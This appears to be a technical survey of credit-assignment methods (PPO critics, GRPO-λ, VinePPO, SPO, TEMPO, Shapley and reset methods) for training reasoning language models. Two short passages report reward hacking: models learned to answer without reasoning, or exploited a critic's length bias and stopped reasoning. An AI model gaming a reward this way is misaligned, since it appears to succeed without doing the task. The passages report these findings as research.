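With α = 0.05, λ is 0.999 for an answer of 20,000 tokens. Half the credit for a decisive step then reaches a token about 700 places earlier, compared with 14 places at λ = 0.95.

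On the 2024 AIME, with a 32-billion-parameter model, plain PPO scored 5 because the model learned to answer at once without reasoning. VAPO scored 60, and DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO without a critic, scored 50. Removing the critic's early training lowered VAPO's score to 11, removing the separate λ for the critic's targets lowered it to 33, and fixing λ for the weights lowered it to 45. But VAPO's other changes don't involve the critic, and one of them, an extra reward for imitating correct answers, added about 6 points by itself. Shan and colleagues found a much smaller gain from a similar repaired critic on an 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 50.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.2 for GRPO. Their reasoning critic raised the average to 51.9 but took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO.

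Several 2026 papers look for further causes. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found that only 5% of their starting model's answers above 24,000 tokens were correct, against 62% late in training. A critic trained on the early answers therefore learns to predict failure for long answers. To avoid this, they train the critic in advance on answers from models of different strengths. They also found that the critic's new output layer, with 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. The usual cap on gradient size then shrank the updates to the rest of the network almost to nothing. Smaller starting values for that layer and a looser cap reduced the problem.

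*Unlocking the Critic* instead attributes the instability to the language model's updates. Its earlier runs, which made 2 to 16 updates on each batch of answers, either lost nearly all their variety or became steadily more random. Both problems lessened with one update per batch. These explanations are compatible, and few experiments have tested them against each other.

A critic does the most harm at the start, before it has learned anything. In the *Unlocking the Critic* runs, explained variance began at −32, meaning that the critic's errors were far larger than the spread of the rewards. *EVPO* (2026) proves that subtracting the critic's prediction adds variance exactly when explained variance is below zero. Its method therefore subtracts the batch's average reward instead, and switches to the critic once explained variance turns positive. In tests on four tasks, this did better than either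 baseline alone.

S3AC is the largest test of a repaired critic so far, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. At 35 billion parameters it averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, against 76.4 for an improved GRPO. At 397 billion it averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, against 85.1. The 35-billion-parameter run also used the critic to pick problems of medium difficulty. With randomly picked problems it scored 79.0, which kept 2.6 points of its 4.1-point lead. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the runs with different seeds.

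These gains are weak evidence that the critic picks out the tokens that mattered. S3AC uses VAPO's formula for λ with α = 1.5, thirty times VAPO's value. At that setting, the first token of an answer gets 51% of the credit for a decisive step at the end, however long the answer is, and every token in between gets more. Even with a perfect critic, filler before the decisive step would get at least half as much credit as the step. The critic can still help by lowering the weights once an answer is clearly going to succeed or fail, and by penalizing failure less on hard problems than on easy ones.

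### Smaller and separate critics

Shan and colleagues found that critics with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters make similar errors, so a small critic may do as well as a large one. Shen and colleagues mention AsyPPO, a method that uses several critics together and has "mini-critics" in its title. *SPO++* (2026), which deals with training on one answer per problem, describes two other designs. V₀ is a general-purpose value model that stays frozen during training and predicts success from the problem alone. It can replace GRPO's group mean, but it cannot distinguish tokens within an answer. SAPO combines the language model and the critic in one network.

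*Unlocking the Critic* uses a frozen critic as the reward, so this stage of training needs no checked answers. The critic scored longer answers lower than shorter ones to the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43). A model trained on the raw score exploited this and stopped reasoning. Correcting the scores for length and rounding them to 0 or 1 removed the incentive. If the critic were used as a baseline instead, the same bias would only add noise at λ = 1, but with λ near 0 it could slightly penalize each extra token, including useful ones.

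### GRPO-λ: traces without a critic

In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of GAE without training a critic. They started by regrouping the GAE sum. GAE gives each token a weighted sum of the later changes δ. Giving each change to all the earlier tokens, multiplied by λ for each token of distance, produces the same total update. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an eligibility trace.

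The regrouping still needs the changes δₜ, which normally come from the critic. GRPO-λ puts the rollout's group weight wᵢ in place of every one of them. A token with n tokens left in the answer, counting itself, then gets

wᵢ(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = wᵢ(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

apart from the effects of PPO's limit on the size of updates. At λ = 0.99 the last token gets wᵢ, a token 100 places from the end gets about 63wᵢ, and tokens more than a few hundred places from the end get nearly 100wᵢ. In a long answer this is close to uniform credit at a hundred times the scale, with a taper at the end. The weight depends on a token's position and not on whether the token helped.

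The paper justifies this by bounding how far the group mean can be from the value of a later prefix. The bound depends on the chance that the answer has already ended, and it holds on average over prefixes but not for each one. In the three-step example, the value falls from 0.5 to 0 as soon as the model picks the wrong method, long before the answer ends.

GRPO-λ nevertheless had a higher average score than GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested. The gains were 1.2 and 2.8 points for two models of 1.5 billion parameters, 5.8 points for one of 3 billion and 2.2 points for one of 7 billion. But the method also limits negative weights to −0.1, so wrong answers affect the model much less than right ones, and this alone could change the results. A variant with the opposite pattern, in which the weight on each token's loss grows from 1 at the first token towards 100, performed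 about as well on average, so the gains probably did not come from finding the tokens that mattered. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that GRPO-λ trained less stably than GRPO and moved further from the starting model.

### What large-scale training uses

Most developers that publish their methods train large reasoning models without a critic. Shen and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi as examples. The main published exception is GLM-5.2, an open model of 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its agent training uses a method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026).

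Hou and colleagues returned to a critic more for speed than for credit assignment. GRPO must wait for the slowest rollout in each group, and in agent tasks some rollouts take far longer than others. With a critic as the baseline, one rollout per task is enough, and training can use each one as soon as it finishes. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a large set of answers, update it twice for every update of the language model, and freeze its attention layers because those layers had made its training unstable.

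They also change GAE for agents. The formula skips the text that tools return and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next. The last token of an action therefore gets the credit or blame for any change in the chance of success that the tool's reply causes, even if the change is due to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same stability measures reached 27.0%.

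Much of this success may come from pretraining the critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without the pretrained critic, which is not public. In that reproduction, GRPO did better than the critic-based method on single-turn reasoning but worse on agent tasks.

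## How does resampling from the middle of an answer measure what a step contributed?

The most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to let the model finish the answer several times and count the successes. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) does this at every step of an answer and uses PPO's update without a critic.

### From one rollout to a credit for each step

VinePPO processes each rollout in a training batch as follows:

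1. The model writes a complete answer, and the scorer gives it a reward R of 1 or 0.
2. A program splits the answer into reasoning steps.
3. At the start of each step, the program feeds the prompt and the steps so far back to the same model, which writes K fresh continuations through to a final answer.
4. The scorer marks the continuations. Their average reward is the estimated value of that prefix, V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K)/K.
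5. The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For the last step, R takes the place of the estimate after it.
6. Every token in a step gets that step's credit as its weight, and PPO updates the model on the original answer.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for splitting an answer as simple, e.g. a new step at each line break. VinePPO's main experiments used nine continuations per step (K = 9), so an answer of seven steps needs 63. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) puts VinePPO's total at about 500 samples per question, although VinePPO trains on only eight rollouts per question at a time.

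The update does not train on the continuations, because each has only a final reward. Finding out which steps in a continuation mattered would require sampling further continuations from points within it. Without those, every token in the continuation would get the same credit.

### Why one continuation is enough on average

A single continuation from a prefix of value 0.4 earns a reward of 1 four times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.4. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with one continuation (K = 1), and averaging more continuations reduces its spread. The difference between two such estimates is, on average, the true change in value.

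The continuations must come from the current model, because the value of a prefix depends on which model finishes the answer. They must also be sampled independently of the original rollout. If VinePPO counted that rollout among the K continuations from the prefix before a step, a good step would raise the value estimate before it as well as the one after it, and so lose part of its credit. GRPO's group mean reduces credit in a similar way because it includes the rollout being scored.

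Giving every token in a step the same credit does not bias the update either. For a token in the middle of a step, the estimate at the start of the step depends only on text before the token, so it drops out of the average update, like any baseline. The estimate at the end of the step, averaged over the ways the model might have finished the step, equals the token's own Q. But in any single rollout, the token also gets credit for the rest of its step. Credit is still uniform within each step, but the tokens that share it now span about a line instead of the whole answer.

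Each intermediate value estimate is added to the credit of the step before it and subtracted from the credit of the step after it. If the continuations sampled for an estimate happen to do unusually badly, the step before it gets too little credit and the step after it gets too much, by the same amount. These errors cancel in the sum, so the credits of a rollout always add up to its reward R minus the estimated value of the bare prompt.

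### The vine method of 2015

The name "vine" comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. One version of TRPO, "single path", learned from ordinary runs. The other, "vine", first generated a set of runs as trunks and picked some of the states along them. From each of these states, it tried several actions and simulated a short run after each, like the offshoots of a vine. It could also use the same random numbers in all the branches from a state, so that differences between them came more from the actions than from luck.

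For the same number of estimates, the vine version compared actions with much less noise than the single-path version. But it needed far more calls to the simulator, which also had to be able to return to any earlier state. Few environments allow this. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a widely used reinforcement learning toolkit, only lets a program reset an environment to its starting state. The single-path version doesn't need to return to earlier states and can run on a physical robot.

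Text generation, unlike many reinforcement learning environments, can easily be restarted from any intermediate point, because the whole state is the prompt and the tokens so far. Returning to step 3 of an answer only requires feeding the prompt and the first two steps back to the model. Chess and Go positions are also easy to restore, and AlphaGo judged positions partly by playing games out from them. TRPO's vine version updated the policy on the actions sampled in its branches, while VinePPO uses its branches only to measure the steps of the original answer.

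When a model uses tools, feeding the earlier text back no longer restores the full state. For example, it does not bring back a file the agent has deleted. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer it works in, and restores it before each branch. Zhang distinguishes restoring a snapshot from re-feeding text, and adds that even re-fed text does not reproduce the model's original computation exactly.

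### Worked answers with their credits

In the main example of Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model has to find a/b when (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is a pure imaginary number. Its estimated chance of success starts at 0.4 and is still 0.4 after an opening sentence that introduces the expansion. The chance rises to 1 once the model has written the expansion correctly, so that step gets a credit of 0.6. The three steps after it get zero.

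A second problem asks for the height n of the vertex of the parabola y = −3x² − 30x − 81. The credits in this answer are less concentrated:

| Step | What the model does | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes −3 out of the terms with x | 0.0 |
| 2 | Decides to add 25 inside the parentheses to complete the square | 0.2 |
| 3 | Writes the new expression and subtracts (−3)(25) to compensate | 0.5 |
| 4 | Writes the parentheses as a square | 0.0 |
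| 5 | Combines the constants into −6 | 0.0 |
| 6 | Recalls where the vertex of such a parabola lies | 0.0 |
| 7 | Reads off the vertex (−5, −6) | 0.0 |
| 8 | States that n = −6 | 0.0 |

The credits add up to 0.7, so the model solved this problem about three times in ten. Step 3 probably receives the most credit because it is easy to forget to multiply the 25 by the −3 outside the parentheses, which gives the wrong constant. Steps 4 to 8 are all necessary, and the last one contains the answer that the scorer checks, but they receive no credit because the model nearly always gets them right after step 3.

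A third answer is wrong. The problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and asks for g(4), which requires finding the x for which f(x) = 4. The model instead sets out to calculate f(4), and that step gets −0.6. The later steps carry out the mistaken plan and get 0. GRPO would penalize all five steps equally, including the first, which only repeats a fact from the question.

In another published answer, two steps get credits of −0.3 and +0.4, although Kazemnejad and colleagues describe them as neither wrong nor insightful. Such credits can be real, because they measure how a step changes this particular model's chance of success. A sound step gets a negative credit if it leads to a calculation that the model often gets wrong. But noise can also produce these credits. With nine continuations per estimate and values near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of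 about 0.24, so a credit of −0.3 would not be unusual for a step that did nothing. The illustrations may use a different number of continuations from the training runs, since no multiple of 1/9 rounds to the 0.5 in the parabola answer.

### Most steps have little credit to receive

Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted the credits of many steps on part of MATH, and most were at or near zero for both of their models. Part of the reason is that the squared advantages in a rollout add up, on average, to the variance of the reward, as Foster and colleagues show. That variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving the problem. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the total averages 0.25. One step with a credit of ±0.5 would account for all of it. If ten steps shared it equally, each would have a typical credit of about ±0.16, and if 190 steps did, each would have about ±0.04.

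Credit is therefore harder to measure in long answers. At an undecided prefix, nine continuations are too few to detect a credit of 0.04 in a single rollout, because the standard error of the estimate is six times as large. These errors average out over many rollouts, but a single long answer is informative only if a few steps have most of the credit, as in the short published examples.

VinePPO leaves steps with a credit of exactly zero out of the loss. This removes filler steps when the outcome is already decided, but usually not when it is still undecided. Suppose a filler step begins and ends at a value of 0.5. Nine continuations sampled from before the step and nine from after it have the same number of successes only 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the step gets a positive or negative credit by chance.

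### Accuracy against PPO and methods with uniform credit

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and MATH. They first trained each model on the worked solutions in the training set. Each method then used 64 rollouts per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data.

Besides PPO and GRPO, they compared VinePPO with three methods that give all tokens of an answer the same weight. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. RestEM repeatedly trains the model on its own correct answers. DPO-Positive is a version of DPO with an extra penalty for making a correct answer less probable. The table gives percent accuracy on the test problems.

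| Method | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RestEM | 42.8 | 17.3 | 72.0 | 34.9 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 46.4 | 19.2 | 74.4 | 37.6 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

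VinePPO had the highest accuracy in all four settings, beating PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points. In three of them, PPO's lead over GRPO was larger than VinePPO's lead over PPO. The exception was RhoMath on MATH, where PPO barely beat GRPO and VinePPO added almost five points. The critic served only as a baseline in these runs, so much of PPO's gain over uniform credit may come from giving tokens smaller weights once the answer's outcome is clear.

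Kazemnejad and colleagues say that their PPO and VinePPO runs differ only in how they estimate values, and that the comparison therefore isolates the effect of credit assignment. But the formula for credit also differs, because PPO at λ = 1 gives filler before the decisive step as much credit as the step itself, and VinePPO does not. A run that subtracted Monte Carlo values from the final reward would show how much of the gain comes from more accurate values and how much from the different formula.

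Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively for good PPO settings and used them unchanged for VinePPO, which favoured PPO. For GRPO and RLOO, they started from the same settings and adjusted the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The sample count favoured VinePPO, because the 64 rollouts per question do not include its continuations. Generating these made each VinePPO update slower, but in their timings VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner.

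### The effect of K

With RhoMath, accuracy rose each time Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations:

| Dataset | PPO | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 18.1 | 19.9 | 21.2 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 53.4 |

Each tripling of the number of continuations added 1.3 to 1.8 points, with no sign of levelling off at nine. With one continuation, VinePPO tied with PPO on GSM8K and beat GRPO by 5.5 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH. It probably beat GRPO because many prefixes in these short answers are already decided, so one continuation gives their exact value, even though at undecided prefixes it gives filler a noisier weight than uniform credit does.

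Singh and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing from extra continuations, but they kept GRPO's uniform weight and its noise. VinePPO uses the Monte Carlo credit alone as the weight, so better estimates can remove more of the noise. Singh's group also compared single updates, while Kazemnejad and colleagues compared whole training runs.

### Equal training accuracy and equal distance from the start

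A method can reach high accuracy on its training problems partly by memorizing them, so Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted each method's test accuracy against its training accuracy. At the same training accuracy, VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets. RestEM had the lowest, and overfitted towards the end of training.

One explanation is that uniform credit also reinforces wording that only helps on one problem. VinePPO reinforces a smaller part of the answer, which is more likely to transfer to other problems. The plots are consistent with this but do not test it, because they show accuracy and not which tokens changed. VinePPO also uses many more samples per problem, which could itself make its updates generalize better.

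The second comparison uses KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. PPO and VinePPO both penalize this divergence. At equal KL divergence, VinePPO was more accurate on both datasets. With DeepSeekMath on GSM8K, where the two methods ended only 1.2 points apart, VinePPO reached its accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than PPO.

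Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's lower KL divergence to the steps with zero credit, which VinePPO leaves alone while PPO keeps changing them. This explanation makes sense because random changes to incidental choices increase the divergence without improving accuracy. The lower divergence is also the most direct evidence in the paper that VinePPO changes less incidental content. But KL divergence adds up the changes at all tokens, so a lower total could also come from smaller changes at tokens that matter.

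VinePPO also handled varied answers better than PPO did. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. When DeepSeekMath was trained on MATH, higher temperatures sped up learning with VinePPO over the first third of training. They did not help PPO, whose training diverged at the highest of the three temperatures. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic had to generalize over too wide a range of prefixes, a problem that resampling avoids because it estimates each prefix's value from new samples.

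### Reruns and longer answers

Foster and colleagues reran VinePPO and PPO on RhoMath, using the VinePPO code and its original settings. VinePPO scored 22.8% on MATH and 53.2% on GSM8K, each 0.2 points below the published result. PPO scored 19.1% and 51.1%, each one point above the published result. VinePPO's lead therefore shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 points on MATH and from 3.3 to 2.1 on GSM8K. About a point of each published gap was probably due to chance.

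The paper's own method, LILO, chooses training problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. It raised PPO's accuracy to 21.8% on MATH and 53.2% on GSM8K, and VinePPO's to 24.9% and 55.9%. VinePPO still led by about three points, so better credit assignment and better problem selection seem to help separately. On GSM8K, LILO improved PPO as much as replacing its critic with resampling did.

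Guo and colleagues also compare their method with VinePPO on GSM8K, but they took the VinePPO and PPO figures from the original paper. They ran GRPO themselves and got 45.7%, slightly above the original 44.6%. They left VinePPO out of their experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long answers, because they considered it impractical there.

Resampling is difficult for long answers because each step needs its own continuations. *GPO* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on hard reasoning problems, where the reasoning averaged about 190 lines. If every line were a step, VinePPO with K = 9 continuations per step would need about 1,700 continuations for each answer. GPO instead grouped every 15 lines into one step, leaving about 13 prefixes to measure. It used the estimates to find the pivotal steps and then trained the model with DPO. On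 200 test questions, the resulting model was more accurate than both the starting model and one trained with ordinary DPO.

This is some evidence that resampling still gives a useful signal in long answers. But assigning credit to 15 lines at once is much coarser than assigning it to a single line, and training with DPO differs from VinePPO's update. *TPPO* (2026) avoids the extra continuations and tries to improve the critic instead.

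The direct evidence for VinePPO comes from two models, small even for their time, that wrote short answers. The outcome of a short answer is often settled after a few lines, which suits the method. Current reasoning models write far longer answers and may abandon an approach or correct a mistake late. The outcome can then stay uncertain for much longer, so credits estimated from nine continuations per prefix would be noisier.

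Even in short answers, VinePPO does not identify critical tokens. In the answer about complex numbers, every token of the expansion gets +0.6, including the opening parenthesis and the copied left-hand side, though the outcome probably depended on a few signs and coefficients. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe assigning credit by step as a compromise between detail and computation. The same procedure would give each token its own credit if a developer sampled continuations at every token.

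## Can fewer, better-placed branches do the same job?

VinePPO samples continuations at every line break, even when the step there doesn't affect the outcome. In the parabola answer of the previous section, six of the eight steps had zero credit. Several later methods save samples by branching only where the outcome still seems uncertain, or by training on the branches instead of discarding them.

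### Cutting where the model was unsure

Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), by Guo and colleagues, cuts an answer into segments that need not match lines or sentences. SPO usually starts a new segment after every five cutpoints, which are tokens that the model wrote with a probability below 0.9. The chain form of SPO samples nine continuations at each segment boundary to estimate the value there. It then credits each segment with the value after it minus the value before it, as VinePPO does for each line.

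The rule works because V(s) is an average over the possible next tokens, so a token with probability π can change the value by at most 1 − π, or 0.01 for a token at 0.99. Many such tokens in a row could still add up to a large change, but a short stretch cannot, so continuations sampled at both ends of it would measure nearly the same value twice. For a fixed number of segments, Guo and colleagues minimize the sum of the squared cutpoint counts, which spreads the cutpoints evenly among the segments.

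In the published example, a woman sells 20 cypress, 600 pine and 24 maple trees. The model swaps two of the numbers and writes that there are 600 maples. It gave the digit 6 a low probability, so that token is a cutpoint. The next line completes the swap with 24 pines, and every token in it has a probability of at least 0.9. VinePPO would make a separate estimate at the end of that line and assign the line a credit near zero.

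The last line contains another cutpoint, the 5 in a wrongly subtracted 150. Guo and colleagues suggest that a different digit might have made the equation correct. But the total for the trees was already wrong by then, so the answer would probably have been wrong whatever the model subtracted. A low probability means that the model had alternatives at that point, but not that they had a different chance of success.

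With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, the chain form reached 56.7%, against 53.4% in the published VinePPO results, and took less time to generate samples. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of cutting answers: at line breaks, into three segments by token count, and after every fifth cutpoint. The last gave the best accuracy with the fewest continuations, using fewer than three segments for an average answer. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO roughly matched VinePPO while using far fewer segments.

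### Crediting only the low-probability tokens

SPO can also use an optional mask that gives a segment's credit to the cutpoints alone and leaves the other tokens out of the reward part of the loss, since near-certain tokens can hardly have changed the value. Removing the mask lowered the chain form's accuracy from 56.7% to 55.0%. Adding it to GRPO, which estimates no values inside an answer, raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. This closed nearly three quarters of the gap between plain GRPO and SPO without extra samples.

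It is unclear why the filter helps so much. The gradient of a token's log-probability is already small when the model is nearly certain of the token, so filtering out such tokens removes little of the gradient. But SPO averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so if one in ten remains, each counts ten times as much. Part of the gain may come from these larger updates on uncertain tokens. Guo and colleagues suggest that the filter also reduces overfitting.

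The mask does not separate critical tokens from incidental ones. If the model is equally likely to write "First" or "To start", its choice has a probability of 0.5, so it counts as a cutpoint and receives the full credit of its segment.

### Training on the branches

SPO's tree form trains on its continuations, whereas the chain form discards them, as VinePPO does. For a GSM8K question, the program samples six openings of 30 tokens, extends each in six ways by another 30 tokens, and finishes each of the resulting 36 beginnings in six ways, for 216 answers. A finished answer's value is its reward, and an earlier segment's value is the average value of its six extensions. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of the six segments that start from the same prefix. The loss omits segments with zero credit. To keep one question from dominating an update, Guo and colleagues spread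 its answers over eight updates.

Credit becomes less precise later in the answer. The value of an opening is estimated from 36 finished answers, that of a middle segment from six, and that of a last segment from one. The last segment is therefore credited like a GRPO rollout in a group of six, with the same weight on every token. When Guo and colleagues moved to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and longer answers, they used segments of 600 tokens, so all tokens after the first 1,200 received the same credit. In an answer that reached the training limit of 4,096 tokens, this stretch was nearly 2,900 tokens long.

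They compared this form with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, under different limits on the length of the text. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Length limit in the test | Starting model | GRPO | SPO, tree form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

When the model has plenty of room for long answers, the lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8, or four problems in 500. The tree form mainly taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which Guo and colleagues attribute to more precise credit. This is consistent with uniform credit reinforcing padding, but the test did not measure which parts of the answers became shorter.

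Related methods differ in where they branch. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) reports that TreeRL branches at tokens where the model is uncertain, and that TreeRPO compares sibling steps at each level of the tree. TreePO reuses the computation for beginnings that several answers share. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes TreePO's credit as a set of comparisons, one at each branching depth, instead of GRPO's single group comparison.

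### Values from rollouts that share a beginning

Tran and colleagues do without a special sampler. GRPO already draws several rollouts from each prompt, and some of them begin with the same words. Their procedure, Prefix-to-Tree, arranges the group as a tree that forks wherever two rollouts first differ. The value of a prefix is the average reward of all the rollouts that pass through it. Their training method, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to GRPO's weight. For token t of rollout i, with group mean m and standard deviation d, the weight is

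[rᵢ − m + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] / d

Suppose three of six rollouts are correct, so m and d are both 0.5. Four rollouts begin with "Let", and three of those are correct. The other two begin with "We", and both are wrong. The value is 0.5 before the first word, 0.75 after "Let" and 0 after "We". GRPO gives every token a weight of +1 in the correct rollouts and −1 in the wrong ones. TEMPO gives "Let" a weight of +1.5 in the correct rollouts and −0.5 in the wrong one, and it gives "We" a weight of −2. Where the tree doesn't fork, the value stays the same and the token keeps its GRPO weight.

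Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its estimated value equals its own reward from then on, so the corrections stop at the last fork. A group of seven rollouts can fork at most six times. Independent answers rarely share more than their first words, so most corrections probably fall there, on choices that may affect only the wording. Tran and colleagues found that the most frequent fork tokens in mathematics included "let", "find", "solve" and "suppose", and interpreted them as choices of strategy. Some may be, but "let" is also a common way to open a sentence.

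The corrections are also small in total. Over a whole rollout they sum to rᵢ − m, the weight GRPO gives a single token. In a 1,000-token answer, TEMPO keeps the 1,000 uniform weights and adds corrections whose sum equals just one of them.

The reported gains are large for such a small change. With six rollouts per prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.0% on MATH with TEMPO and 82.4% with GRPO, while Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% and 87.6%. On medical exam questions, TEMPO added about three points to each model's score. But in a separate test with groups of three to nine rollouts, TEMPO's lead on MATH with the smaller model was only 0.5 to 2 points. Tran and colleagues also found that models learned faster on prompts whose trees had more forks at the start of training. Those prompts may have differed in other ways, such as in how predictably the model began its answers.

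### Shapley values for reasoning steps

A difference in value credits a step for what it adds at its position in the sequence. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages what a player adds to a team over all the orders in which the players could join. Zhang lists three properties that make it attractive: the credits add up to the total reward, players who contribute equally receive equal credit, and a player who never adds anything receives zero. Calculating it exactly requires the value of every subset of players, which means 1,024 subsets for ten reasoning steps.

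*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the steps of an answer. It reorders the steps into alternative chains and measures how much each step contributes when it joins them, which gives the step's Sequential Shapley Value. A step that makes no marginal contribution gets zero credit, and the method can remove such steps to shorten the reasoning. This addresses incidental content more directly than the other methods do, since they only leave it unrewarded.

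On seven benchmarks, Li and colleagues report better results than three methods with uniform credit (RLOO, GRPO and DAPO) and two with finer credit (VinePPO and SPO). In the best cases, accuracy improved by 11.6%, with 18.1% fewer tokens and 1.6 times the reasoning efficiency of the basic methods. The drop in tokens is consistent with training no longer reinforcing useless steps, but deleting steps could by itself shorten answers, whatever credit the remaining steps received.

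A Shapley value can also reward a step that changed nothing. Suppose an answer contains two checks of the same sum, and the chance of success is 0.5 with neither check and 0.9 with one or both. In the order written, the first check has an advantage of 0.4 and the second an advantage of 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.2, so training would reinforce the redundant check as strongly as the useful one. Averaging is more helpful when two steps work only in combination, because the advantage then assigns all the credit to the later step, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Another problem is that reordering may put a step that uses a result before the step that derives it, producing text the model would hardly ever write.

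Other methods use Shapley values without resampling continuations. *SCAR* (2025) calculates them from a learned reward model and gives each unit of text its share of the reward when the unit ends, so it depends on the kind of grader that SSVPO avoids. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) trains models for search and recommendation by dividing the advantage of a whole answer among its segments, without a value model.

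### Restarting a failed answer

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) takes extra samples only from answers that went wrong. For each prompt, the program samples rollouts until one fails and keeps that one as the seed. It fills a base group with four ordinary rollouts from the prompt. Then it returns to one step of the seed, keeps the text before that step, and samples four new endings, which form a second group. Each group gets GRPO weights from its own mean and standard deviation. In the second group, the loss covers only the new endings, not the shared prefix.

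The two versions of the method choose the restart point differently. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step of the seed at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its failed answer with numbered steps, tells it the result is wrong, and asks for the number of the first step it cannot justify. The program then restarts just before that step.

Samanta and colleagues set the seed aside to keep the base group a fair sample, but removing the first failure tilts the group towards success. If the model fails half the time, the first rollout left in the group will be correct 75% of the time. This tilt does not favour any particular wording, because incidental wording choices are independent of the rewards that determine which rollout is removed.

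### The theorem on where to restart

The theoretical case for SRPO concerns p, the share of the prefixes the model visits that are improvable, meaning that at least one possible next step has an advantage of τ or more. The theorem compares two versions of conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm that estimates advantages at sampled prefixes and then moves the policy slightly towards the best actions. One version samples prefixes at random. The other uses an oracle that correctly identifies whether a prefix is improvable, and it samples and changes the policy only at improvable prefixes. In the theorem, H is the number of steps in an answer and R is the largest possible reward per step.

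| | Random restarts | Restarts chosen by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed, in proportion to | 1/(τ²p²) | 1/τ² |
| Guaranteed improvement per update | τ²p²/(8HR) | τ²p/(16HR) |

The oracle reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/p² and raises the guaranteed improvement by a factor of 1/(2p). Samanta and colleagues ignore the constants in their summary and give the second factor as 1/p. If one prefix in ten is improvable, the oracle needs a hundredth as many samples and guarantees about five times the improvement.

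Branching only at improvable prefixes takes fewer samples because it avoids diluting the signal. When the other prefixes have almost nothing to gain, the average gain at a random prefix is only about pτ, compared with at least τ at an improvable one. The noise in a single sample is about the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size. The improvement is also larger, because updating only the improvable prefixes changes the model's behaviour less, which lets the algorithm safely take a larger step.

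The sample count includes only the compute-heavy continuations. It omits the oracle queries, about 1/p for each improvable prefix found, on the paper's assumption that they take little compute. The guarantee also applies only to a single update with a perfect oracle. SRPO replaces the oracle with the model's own prediction of where its first mistake occurs, and the model may be unable to solve the problem even from a correct prefix.

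### Results with eight rollouts per prompt

Samanta and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on 400 olympiad problems, using about eight rollouts per prompt for each method. They tested them on ten question sets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten sets with the larger model and on six with the smaller one.

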